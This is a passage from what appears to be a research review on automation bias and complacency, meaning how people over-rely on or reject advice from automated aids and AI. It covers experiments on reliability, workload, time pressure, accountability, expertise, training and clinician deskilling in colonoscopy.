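People can sensibly want stronger evidence of an error when a program is rarely wrong. Suppose an odd-looking total appears on 90% of the invoices that a program gets wrong and 5% of those it gets right. If the program is wrong 20% of the time, an odd total means an 82% chance of an error. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the chance is only 15%. In the second case, a clerk who has learned to ignore odd totals will usually be right, but will miss most of the program's errors. If the clerk can check quickly by opening the invoice, a 15% chance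 of an error is still a good reason to do so.

Manzey and colleagues found no such effect over a few hours. Six of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 after 20 correct ones. But so few students made the error that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined complacency and automation bias in a single model in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). It works as follows:

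1. A person's attitudes and the aid's properties, such as its reliability, create a tendency to check that aid less.
2. The situation determines whether the person acts on this tendency. Someone with several other tasks is more likely to do so than someone with nothing else to do.
3. The person then gives less attention to the evidence behind the aid's output, either by skipping it or by looking without taking it in.
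4. The person's understanding of the situation gets worse, which does no visible harm while the aid is right.
5. When the aid fails, the person makes an error of omission or commission.
6. The outcome changes the tendency in step 1. Uneventful use strengthens it, and a failure that the person notices weakens it.

The loop in the last step can reinforce carelessness for a long time. A clerk who stops checking a program that is wrong 1% of the time has a 61% chance of approving 50 invoices in a row without letting an error through. Even when an error gets through, the clerk won't find out unless somebody reports it.

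Manzey and colleagues' second experiment supports the part of the loop that involves failures. Students who saw the aid fail at the start later opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among students who had not. The difference lasted through 20 correct diagnoses, although the first group's trust in the aid partly recovered. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an early failure followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

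The idea that people check an aid less after a period without errors has less support. Students' trust rose while the aid worked, but they did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings over time. In the first experiment, they gradually dropped only the readings that were useful but not essential, which is arguably good practice. A decline in necessary checks may take months to appear, longer than any such experiment lasts.

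People sometimes look at evidence that an aid is wrong and still miss the error. The model explains this better than the older idea that people merely fail to check. It is less useful for prediction, because it does not specify how much each influence matters. It also does little to explain why someone who understands the contrary evidence follows the aid anyway.

### AI as a third system of thought

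Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as System 3, which reasons outside the brain and can assist or replace the other two. They distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person uses AI for part of a problem but keeps reasoning, from "cognitive surrender", in which the person adopts the AI's answer without examining it and treats it as their own judgement.

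They consider surrender broader than automation bias, which they associate with particular errors of omission and commission. But Mosier and Skitka had already defined automation bias as using automated cues in place of one's own search and thought, so the two concepts differ less than one might expect from the new name.

The theory predicts that people who surrender will rarely override the AI, justify their answers more briefly and be overconfident even when wrong. The older accounts also predict few overrides, but they address confidence less. Confidence did rise in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but anyone who expects a chatbot to be right would feel more confident after consulting it.

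Shaw and Nave used feedback to test whether people surrendered to the chatbot or simply deferred to it because they thought it accurate. If it was simple deference, learning about their mistakes should weaken the chatbot's influence. Among people who consulted it at least twice, accuracy was about 50 points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, and the gap was still about 44 points with payment and feedback. This does not rule out simple deference, because seven puzzles give people little chance to learn how accurate a chatbot is, and even a sensible user does better when the chatbot is right.

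The way they counted surrender is also a problem. They classified a case as surrender if someone consulted the chatbot when it was wrong and gave its answer, which happened in 73% of such consultations across the three experiments. But the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of first. Someone who had already decided that the ball cost 10 cents and only wanted confirmation would count as surrendering, as would someone who tried to check the answer and made a mistake. Manzey and colleagues' logs show how differently people can arrive at the same final answer.

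The theory's most distinctive prediction is that people may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own. Shaw and Nave's experiments did not test this, but researchers could test it by asking people, some time after they answered, which steps they had worked out themselves.

So far, the theory has no confirmed prediction that clearly distinguishes it from the older accounts. It does draw attention to how often chatbot users, unlike pilots with gauges, have nothing to check the chatbot's answers against.

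### Finding the cause

To find out why people miss an aid's errors, an organisation needs to record what information they open and for how long, both on ordinary cases and on cases with deliberately planted errors. Eye-tracking can also show whether they looked at what they opened. Neither method can reliably distinguish someone who did not take in the evidence from someone who discounted it, so a tester should also ask people, immediately after they decide, what the evidence showed.

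The remedies in the table follow from the causes, but an organisation should test them on seeded errors before relying on them, because plausible remedies can fail. In one of Skitka's experiments, adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions did not reduce errors.

| Cause | What logs or eye-tracking would show | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Attention goes to other tasks | Evidence unopened while the person is busy elsewhere | Remove competing tasks during checks |
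| The output replaces the person's own search | Evidence unopened even when there is time | Ask for the person's own answer first, or make checking quicker |
| The person looks without taking it in | Evidence opened, but for no longer than when the aid is right; the person cannot report it | Have the person record what the evidence shows before seeing the output |
| The person discounts the evidence | Evidence opened and correctly reported, but the aid followed | Show how often the aid and the evidence are each right in similar cases |
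| Disagreeing takes extra work | More wrong outputs accepted where rejection requires extra steps | Make rejecting as easy as accepting |
| The person prefers to act | False alarms followed more often than false reassurances, whatever their source | State the cost of acting needlessly and of failing to act |
| Responsibility feels shared | Less checking when the person believes that the aid or a colleague is also checking | Name one person for each check |
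| Errors are rare | Shorter searches and a smaller share of errors caught as seeded errors become rarer | Seed errors regularly and tell people which ones they missed |

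## How reliability, workload, time pressure and accountability change the risk

How many of an aid's errors people catch depends partly on conditions a manager can change without replacing anyone. These include how often the aid fails, how much other work the person checking it has, how much time they have for each case, and whether they have to answer to anyone afterwards.

### Reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments in which 40 people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment, participants had to steer, manage the fuel and watch the engine gauges. Automation dealt with most of the malfunctions on the gauges, and participants had to step in when it missed one. The automation consistently dealt with about 56% of the malfunctions for some participants and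 about 88% for others. For the rest, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

People using automation with constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those using automation with varying reliability detected 82%. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied.

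A likely reason for the gap is that each switch to the lower reliability level brought a run of failures, which reminded people to look at the gauges. Average reliability can't explain the gap, because the average for the varying automation lay between the two constant levels.

Even the better automation in this experiment missed one malfunction in eight, making it far less reliable than most cockpit equipment. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested automation that failed only once in a session. Only about half of the people who had several tasks noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it late in the session than early. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) compared several levels of reliability and found that people detected a smaller share of failures when the automation was more reliable. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) also found lower detection with higher reliability.

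A company might conclude that it should avoid very reliable aids, but that would usually be a mistake. What matters for safety is how many errors get through:

*errors that get through = aid's error rate × share of its errors that people miss*

Suppose an aid is wrong in 10% of cases and people catch 60% of its errors. The company then considers replacing it, knowing that people will check a better aid less carefully:

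| | Aid's error rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old aid | 10% | 60% | 4% of cases |
| Much better aid | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Much better aid, nobody checks | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Slightly better aid | 6% | 20% | 4.8% |

With the much better aid, people become far worse at checking, but the company still lets through only a fifth as many errors as it did with the old aid. Even if everyone stopped checking, fewer errors would get through than before, because the much better aid makes fewer errors than reviewers of the old one missed. With the slightly better aid, the company lets through more errors than it did with the old one, because the drop in checking outweighs the gain in reliability.

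This arithmetic treats all errors as equally harmful. If the errors that remain with the much better aid each do more than five times as much damage as the old aid's errors, the company is worse off with it. That could happen if the old aid's errors were mostly trivial and the new one fails only on unusual, high-stakes cases.

The better aid also raises the cost of each error the reviewers catch. With the old aid, they catch six errors in every 100 cases. If each check costs $6, as it did for the invoice clerk, the company pays $100 per error caught. With the better aid, they catch two errors in every 1,000 cases, which raises the cost to $3,000 per error. Review is still worth paying for if each error would lose the company $5,000, but not if it would lose $200.

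An aid can also be so unreliable that people do better without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies of aids that diagnose or detect problems and found that aids less than about 70% reliable did more harm than good on average. This threshold varies too much to serve buyers as a general pass mark. The same kind of calculation gave about 41% for missing alerts among Lyell and colleagues' medical students and 36% for Shaw and Nave's chatbot users. A threshold of 70% means that a wrong output lowers performance about 2.3 times as much as a right one raises it (0.7 ÷ 0.3). The thresholds were lower for the students and chatbot users because they made so many mistakes by themselves, which left more room for right outputs to help and less for wrong ones to do harm.

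Making an aid fail on purpose to keep people alert is a bad idea because, as Bainbridge argued, they would stop trusting it. Managers can get some of the same benefit by regularly having people do the work themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants take over the automated gauge task for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and afterwards the participants detected more of the automation's failures. This may work partly because people look at the gauges again and partly because they relearn what normal readings look like.

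To find out whether an upgrade has made the work safer, a manager needs to know the system's error rate and the share of its errors that people miss. The supplier may provide an error rate, but it is better to measure it on the organisation's own cases. The manager can measure how the share missed has changed by planting errors before the upgrade and again a few months after it. A fall in the share caught is not a reason to reverse the upgrade if fewer errors get through and those that do are no more serious than before.

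### Workload

Complacency may not appear in an experiment that gives people a single task, because people caught nearly every failure when they had only the gauges to watch. This probably explains why Thackray and Touchstone saw little sign of it in 1989, since their participants only watched a simulated air traffic display. Their session lasted two hours, whereas people with three tasks were missing most failures after 20 minutes, so boredom or fatigue is unlikely to be the main cause of complacency.

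Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. For example, someone who has to steer while monitoring an automated system's gauges makes a small steering error with every glance at them, and that error is immediately visible.

Wickens and Dixon found that the reliability of a diagnostic aid affected people's performance more when their workload was high, which suggests that busy people rely on the aid to keep up with their other tasks. This is reasonable when the aid is good, but a poor aid harms performance most when people are busiest.

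However, removing other tasks will not help everyone. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people with a single task when the aid's output was hard to verify. A doctor who has to work through a whole case to check a diagnosis has a heavy workload even with no other tasks. For that doctor, a manager would do better to shorten the check, for instance by having the aid show the two or three findings on which its diagnosis depends.

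An aid may not free any time for checking. The students in Skitka's study found the flight task no easier with an aid, and an employer who expects savings may give people more cases as soon as the aid arrives. If a clerk who used to process 100 invoices a day must now approve 200, checking one invoice delays the next, and the employer has created roughly the conditions under which people monitor worst.

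The obvious remedy is to set aside periods only for checking. A manager can test this by choosing at random which days have such periods and comparing the share of seeded errors that people catch on each kind of day. Showing a rise from 40% to 60% would take about 97 seeded errors for each kind of day, and more if a handful of people handle them all. The manager should also track the work that checking displaces, because a backlog of unanswered calls counts against the remedy.

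If people catch more errors on days protected from other work, and logs show that they also open more of the evidence on those days, competing work was probably why they missed errors on other days.

### Time pressure

Time pressure could make people follow an aid more often or less often, or it could have no effect. Even if they follow it more often, their decisions may get better or worse, depending on whether the aid is more accurate than they are.

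Take the earlier example of 1,000 cases in which a person is right 80% of the time, the aid is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Suppose a deadline makes the person give way in 70% of disagreements instead of 50%, without getting any better at choosing which:

| | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the aid is right | 180 | 120 |
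| Disagreements in which the person is right | 80 | 320 |
| Extra correct decisions from giving way more | 36 | 24 |
| Extra wrong decisions from giving way more | 16 | 64 |
| Net effect | 20 more correct | 40 fewer correct |

The overreliance rate rises from 50% to 70% in both columns, but only the person with the poor aid makes worse decisions as a result. Deadlines also tend to make people's own answers less accurate, which does further harm and, when the aid is good, gives them more reason to defer to it.

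Some experiments fit the first column. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looked for targets in a simulation of an uncrewed aircraft. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes similar work by Rice and Keller from 2009. When operators had enough time, they tended to ignore the advice of a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

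Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, found no such benefit. Their participants searched X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, with a highly reliable aid, a less reliable one or none. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and the shorter time made decisions worse with or without an aid. In the second, people inspected the image first, then saw any advice and made a final decision. The shorter time made decisions worse only for people working without an aid.

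Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid did alone, so even under time pressure they must have rejected too much of its correct advice.

Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid can protect people from the effects of time pressure, but only if its advice comes after their own assessment. This is a useful lead for designing screening desks, but it rests on a comparison between two separate experiments. The evidence would be stronger if one experiment had randomly assigned people to see the advice before or after making their own assessment.

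Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had people uncover each X-ray image piece by piece with a mouse to record how much of it they searched. They had five or ten seconds, and for half of the images they had an aid that was 85% reliable. With less time, people were more likely to miss dangerous items, even when they had the aid.

These experiments may disagree partly because people use extra time in different ways. A deadline can improve decisions by leaving people less time to talk themselves out of good advice, or worsen them by leaving less time to search for what the aid missed. A manager can't tell from the length of the deadline which will happen.

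Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recorded people's answers before and after they saw advice from a simulated face recognition system, which makes the effect of time pressure easier to see. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After the photographs disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw the system's answer and gave a final one. Participants knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

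| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answer correct | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Answer changed, all pairs | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Fall in correct answers when the system was wrong | 44% | 45% | 31% |

(The first row follows from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.)

People with two seconds changed their answers more often than people with ten, but their first answers were also wrong more often, so they disagreed with the system more. By a rough calculation, people switched to the system's answer in about half of their disagreements, whether they had two seconds or ten. Most of the extra reliance therefore came from having more disagreements, and this reliance helped because the system was usually right. Having two seconds instead of ten lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points before people saw the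 system's answer, but by only 2.2 points afterwards.

However, when the system was wrong, people with two or five seconds seem to have given up more of their correct answers than people with ten (last row of the table). The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants also could not look at the faces again after the system answered. A border officer who can look again might catch more of the system's errors, but might also lose more of that advantage under a deadline.

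Studies of pathologists and chatbot users found similar results. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists with only ten seconds per image moved further towards the AI's estimate, by an average of 0.54 of the way compared with 0.48 without the limit, on a version of the weight of advice. However, the AI led them to the wrong side of the treatment-test threshold no more often. In Shaw and Nave's study, a 30-second limit hardly changed how often people followed a chatbot's wrong answers.

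When a manager can't give people more time for every case, it makes sense to give the available time to the doubtful ones. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, when the system was wrong, people who had described their first answer as a guess went from right to wrong in 33% of cases, compared with 7% for people who had been definite. An officer could mark an answer as a guess with one key, and a colleague could then check that pair without seeing the system's answer.

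Another option is to show the aid's answer only when it contradicts the person's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) tested this, and people followed the advice less often than when they saw it in every case. When the AI contradicted them, they changed 16% of their correct answers and kept 41% of their wrong ones. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods, so showing only contradictory advice suits work in which accepting the aid's errors is worse than rejecting its correct advice.

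A manager should judge any change in deadlines or the order of work by measuring the overreliance rate and total accuracy together. If both rise, as in the first column of the 1,000-case example, the shorter deadline may be worth keeping.

### Accountability

People are accountable when they expect to have to explain their decisions to someone. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) varied what students in a simulated flight task were accountable for. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than those accountable for nothing. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as keeping the moving target centred, did not have that effect.

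This makes sense if accountability works by directing attention. A student who must explain poor tracking has a reason to watch the target, and can watch it more closely by leaving the gauges to the aid. Similarly, reviewers may work faster but catch fewer errors if their employer holds them accountable for how many files they clear.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless they were held accountable. Perhaps accountable students relied on their own eyes when the aid was poor.

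The evidence that accountability helps professionals is weaker. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made pilots accountable, although pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* also links feeling accountable to checking the automation among students. Pilots already answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers, so an experimenter's instructions may add little.

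Telling people they are responsible for a decision is much weaker than making them explain it. In an experiment on choosing job applicants with a computer's help, telling participants about the system's errors led them to check its output more thoroughly, but telling them they were responsible for the decision did not. A policy stating that "the user remains responsible" may settle who takes the blame, but an organisation should not count on it to improve checking.

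It is also unclear how long the effects of accountability last, as Wilkins (2019) pointed out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability with automation, a count that leaves out the experiment with pilots. In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and got different scores, even with no authority figure in the room. But people who think nobody is collecting data may not try, so the expected interview may explain only part of the difference. The game also did not test whether people caught an aid's mistakes.

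### When accountability pushes people towards the aid

People who must justify a decision may choose the one that is easiest to justify. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, who found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know who their audience will be. Someone who knows what the audience wants to hear can say it without thinking any harder.

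The people a decision-maker answers to may well want them to follow the computer. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla compare decisions about running a business with decisions about what to report to others, for which managers are more accountable. They argue that managers may expect that the people they report to will value an algorithm's advice, and that anticipating a third party's preferences can lead to worse decisions.

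The law can create a similar pressure. In a randomised experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2025), members of the public acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. This is partly fair, since the radiologist dismissed a warning. But a radiologist who expects jurors to judge this way has a reason to act on the AI's false alarms as well, and patients then have tests they don't need.

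Records of overrides can tilt decisions in the same direction. Suppose a company logs every override and finds out about 60% of those that were wrong, but finds out about only 20% of the wrong outputs that its staff accept. Clerks who want to avoid blame will override the program only if

*chance the program is wrong × 20% > chance it is right × 60%*

Clerks will override the program only when they are more than 75% sure that it is wrong. If wrongly overriding and wrongly accepting cost the company the same, it would want them to override whenever they are more than 50% sure. Clerks who are 60% or 70% sure will therefore let the error through, and the override rate in the log will be low and look healthy.

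The company can correct this by investigating a random sample of all decisions, so that a wrong acceptance is as likely to be found as a wrong override. Clerks then have the same reason to avoid both. Reviewers should ask what evidence the clerk looked at, and should not reveal beforehand the program's answer or the one they prefer. Where a missed error is much worse than a needless override, the company can sample more of the acceptances.

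Paying for accuracy is another way to give people a stake in the result. It helped Shaw and Nave's chatbot users, who also got feedback, but had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. A bonus has to reward people for accepting correct AI output as well as for catching errors, because people paid only for finding errors will report too many.

An organisation can introduce the new reviews in randomly chosen teams first and give every team the same mixture of correct outputs and planted errors. If the accountable teams catch more errors than the others without rejecting more correct outputs, they have become better at checking. If they also reject more correct outputs, they may only have become more suspicious, and the organisation has to weigh the errors caught against the correct work delayed. The effect may wear off as the reviews become routine, so the test is worth repeating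 after six months.

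## Who is most susceptible, and what training and experience change

An employer who can't slow the work down might select people who are good at catching an aid's errors, or train existing staff. The evidence for training is stronger, although most studies tested people on the same day they were trained.

### Expertise

Expertise should help, because people who can do the task alone can compare the aid's answer with their own. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

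Trained people may also reject too much good advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort. Everyone judged some cases alone and others with GPT-4 suggestions that were right 80% of the time. The figures below for judgments made with AI are averages over four ways of displaying the suggestions.

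| | Tutors | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Errors where the AI was right, without → with its advice | 25% → 18% | 22% → 11% |
| Errors where the AI was wrong, without → with its advice | 52% → 70% | 54% → 80% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, the tutors lost about 37% of their correct answers and the public lost 56%. When the suggestions were right, the tutors' errors fell by only 28%, compared with 52% for the public. The tutors gave the AI less weight whether it was right or wrong, so they were not clearly better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and both groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

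Chen and colleagues describe the tutors as experts, but their average age was 22 and, without AI, they were no more accurate than the public. Their training may have made them more confident without making them better at this task. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how specialists who are much more skilled than the public would behave.

In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people gave up answers they had called guesses far more often than answers they were sure of. This is sensible for people who know which cases are hard, because it helps them keep their correct answers. But someone who is confident about everything will also reject the aid's corrections.

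### Knowledge of AI and trust in it

In a 2022 survey, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants then usually saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) likens the relation between AI background and automation bias in that survey to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are especially overconfident. On this account, some familiarity with AI makes people more prone to automation bias, and deeper knowledge makes them less so. But the survey had little evidence about deep knowledge, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered its questions about AI correctly.

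In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier images, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in about 8% of cases and the comparison group in 18%. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, trust in AI, AI background and accuracy in practice.

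The cadets' training in AI and military decisions may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice images right, compared with 52% for the public, who were barely better than guessing and so had good reason to take advice.

None of the traits that the statistical model adjusted for predicted who would follow wrong advice. The model explained only about 2% of the variation, by a common approximate measure, even with the difference between cadets and the public included. Because it tested for a straight-line relation with AI background, it could have missed the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn reported.

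Both groups also rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of all easier trials with AI advice and followed wrong advice in 9.0%, compared with 44.4% and 3.9% for the cadets. But the trial totals imply that "rejected" includes every case in which people kept their first answer, even if it already agreed with the advice.

A rough correction is possible if half the advice was right and people's first answers were as accurate as in practice:

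| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up after wrong advice | 35% | 10% |
| Wrong answers kept despite right advice | 80% | 51% |

After the correction, both groups still rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the cadets also appear to have made better use of right advice, whereas Kahn and colleagues found no difference between the groups. The correction is uncertain because the practice images had no time limit and nothing in them was hidden.

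The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that their adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way. This information made almost no difference to the younger members of the public, and neither group responded very differently to AI and human advisers.

Trust in AI did not predict errors in this study, but it did in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. Among the students in Skitka's study who had an aid, those who believed it made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (r = 0.59). Those who thought it gave wrong instructions more often followed fewer of them (r = −0.44), although Skitka interprets this correlation the other way round in the text.

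All three studies measured these beliefs after the task, when spotting the aid's errors could already have shaped them, so the correlations don't show that being suspicious from the start would have helped a student do better.

| Characteristic | Size of the relation | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | After wrong suggestions, 80% of inexperienced and 55% of very experienced radiologists' ratings were wrong | Mixed: Layton and colleagues saw no apparent relation among pilots |
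| Confidence in an answer | People went from right to wrong in 33% of cases when guessing and 7% when sure | One face-matching experiment |
| Trust in AI | Influence of the chatbot's accuracy multiplied by 2.8 per standard deviation | Not found by Kahn and colleagues |
| Knowledge of AI | Rise and fall across nine countries | No straight-line relation in the 2026 comparison |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | Influence of the chatbot's accuracy multiplied by 0.83 per standard deviation | Shaw and Nave's experiments only |
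| Fluid intelligence | Influence of the chatbot's accuracy multiplied by 0.69 per standard deviation | Shaw and Nave's experiments only |

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, is closely related to fluid intelligence, so it may offer similar protection. Shaw and Nave's result is only indirect evidence for this.

### Whether to select people by their traits

None of these traits predicts errors well enough to choose reviewers by. In one of Skitka's experiments, students given ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of an aid's six wrong directions. Choosing only the half more suspicious of the aid would lower that average to about 3.3, if scores follow a bell curve and suspicion measured beforehand predicted errors as well as it did in another of Skitka's experiments (r = −0.44). Explaining automation bias to students, with no selection, lowered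 the average to 2.59.

Selecting reviewers for their suspicion would also favour people who reject good advice. A test that mixes seeded errors with correct outputs measures the relevant skill more directly, but each reviewer would need to check about 97 seeded errors to distinguish someone who catches 60% of errors from someone who catches 40%.

### Explaining the bias and telling people to check

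The experiment in which explanation worked mainly tested whether two people catch more errors than one. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt published it in 2000. In it, 144 students did the simulated flight task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Some students were told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others were told they must. A third group was told to check and also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them.

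| Instructions | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| Explanation of the bias, and you must check | 2.59 |

The full results in Skitka's NASA report show that the explanation reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, with no significant difference between the three kinds of instruction. The abstract of the journal version matches the report on which kind of error the explanation reduced, but the abstract of the conference version does not.

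Merely ordering students to check had no significant effect. The explanation may have worked better because it described a specific mistake that students could watch for each time the aid gave an instruction. When the aid misses an event, students get no instruction to remind them to check. Even with the explanation, students followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. But the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, and only the first could press the buttons. An employer can't conclude from this that a second reviewer is useless, especially one who has no other work and judges the case without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

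### Practising with failures

Letting people experience an aid's failures can work much better than warning them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded, supervised the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues also used. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but during practice it failed for only half of them, when it did not report two of ten faults. They gave feedback after each practice round to make sure the students noticed the failures.

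In the test that followed, the aid worked for nine faults and then missed the tenth. 18% of the students who had practised with failures overlooked that fault, compared with 80% of those who had only received the warning. The first group had also looked at more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 18% of the first group and 22% of the second overlooked it. The second group had apparently learned from one real failure what the first had learned during practice. The benefit of the training was that people first saw the aid fail where it could do no harm.

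Practice with missed alarms didn't help students catch wrong advice. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of all the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. For earlier diagnoses, the students who followed it had checked an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% among those who caught the error.

In another 2008 experiment, with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that those who had received wrong diagnoses from the aid during practice later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it might fail. But they also cite an earlier report of this work, which found that such practice did not make people monitor more closely when the aid reported nothing. Training therefore has to include both problems the aid misses and wrong advice.

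In Manzey and colleagues' experiment with wrong diagnoses, about 21% of participants still followed one during the test. That is about five people, too few to show how many errors the practice prevented. Their second experiment gives firmer evidence that people who have already seen one wrong diagnosis are less likely to follow another.

In that experiment, a single early failure lowered trust sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover the loss. Even then, trust stayed below that of students who had seen no failure. A second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first. The students kept checking nearly everything while their trust recovered, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that someone who trusts an aid again has stopped checking it.

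When an aid rarely makes mistakes, training can show people its failures early by mixing examples of its actual mistakes with correct outputs. The trainer should tell people which mistakes they missed and which correct outputs they rejected, because practice with failures alone could teach them to reject too much.

### Courses in AI literacy

General AI literacy courses teach how AI works and where it fails, but they may not give people practice in catching its errors. In Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial, wrong advice from ChatGPT still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Neither that trial nor their 2026 trial included untrained physicians for comparison.

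The West Point comparison has a similar problem. Cadets differ from the public in their AI study and military training, but also in how the academy selected them and in their skill at the task. To evaluate a course properly, an employer could randomly assign staff to take it now or in six months, then test everyone on the same mix of correct outputs and planted errors before the second group starts.

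### What long use does to people's own skill

Long experience with an aid may make people worse at the work they must take over when it fails. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

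*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Sánchez's review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

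Differences in the patients' age probably explain little of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so age alone would explain the fall only if the share of older patients had dropped by about 29 percentage points. The median age dropped only from 62 to 59. There were also more men in the second period, which should have raised detection.

Workload is a more serious alternative explanation. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may find fewer growths without having lost any skill, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, which would be consistent with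 either a busier clinic or a loss of skill.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. She also notes that detection was below the American target of 35% throughout, so the result may not apply to American doctors. The study gives clinics good reason to monitor unaided performance, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline.

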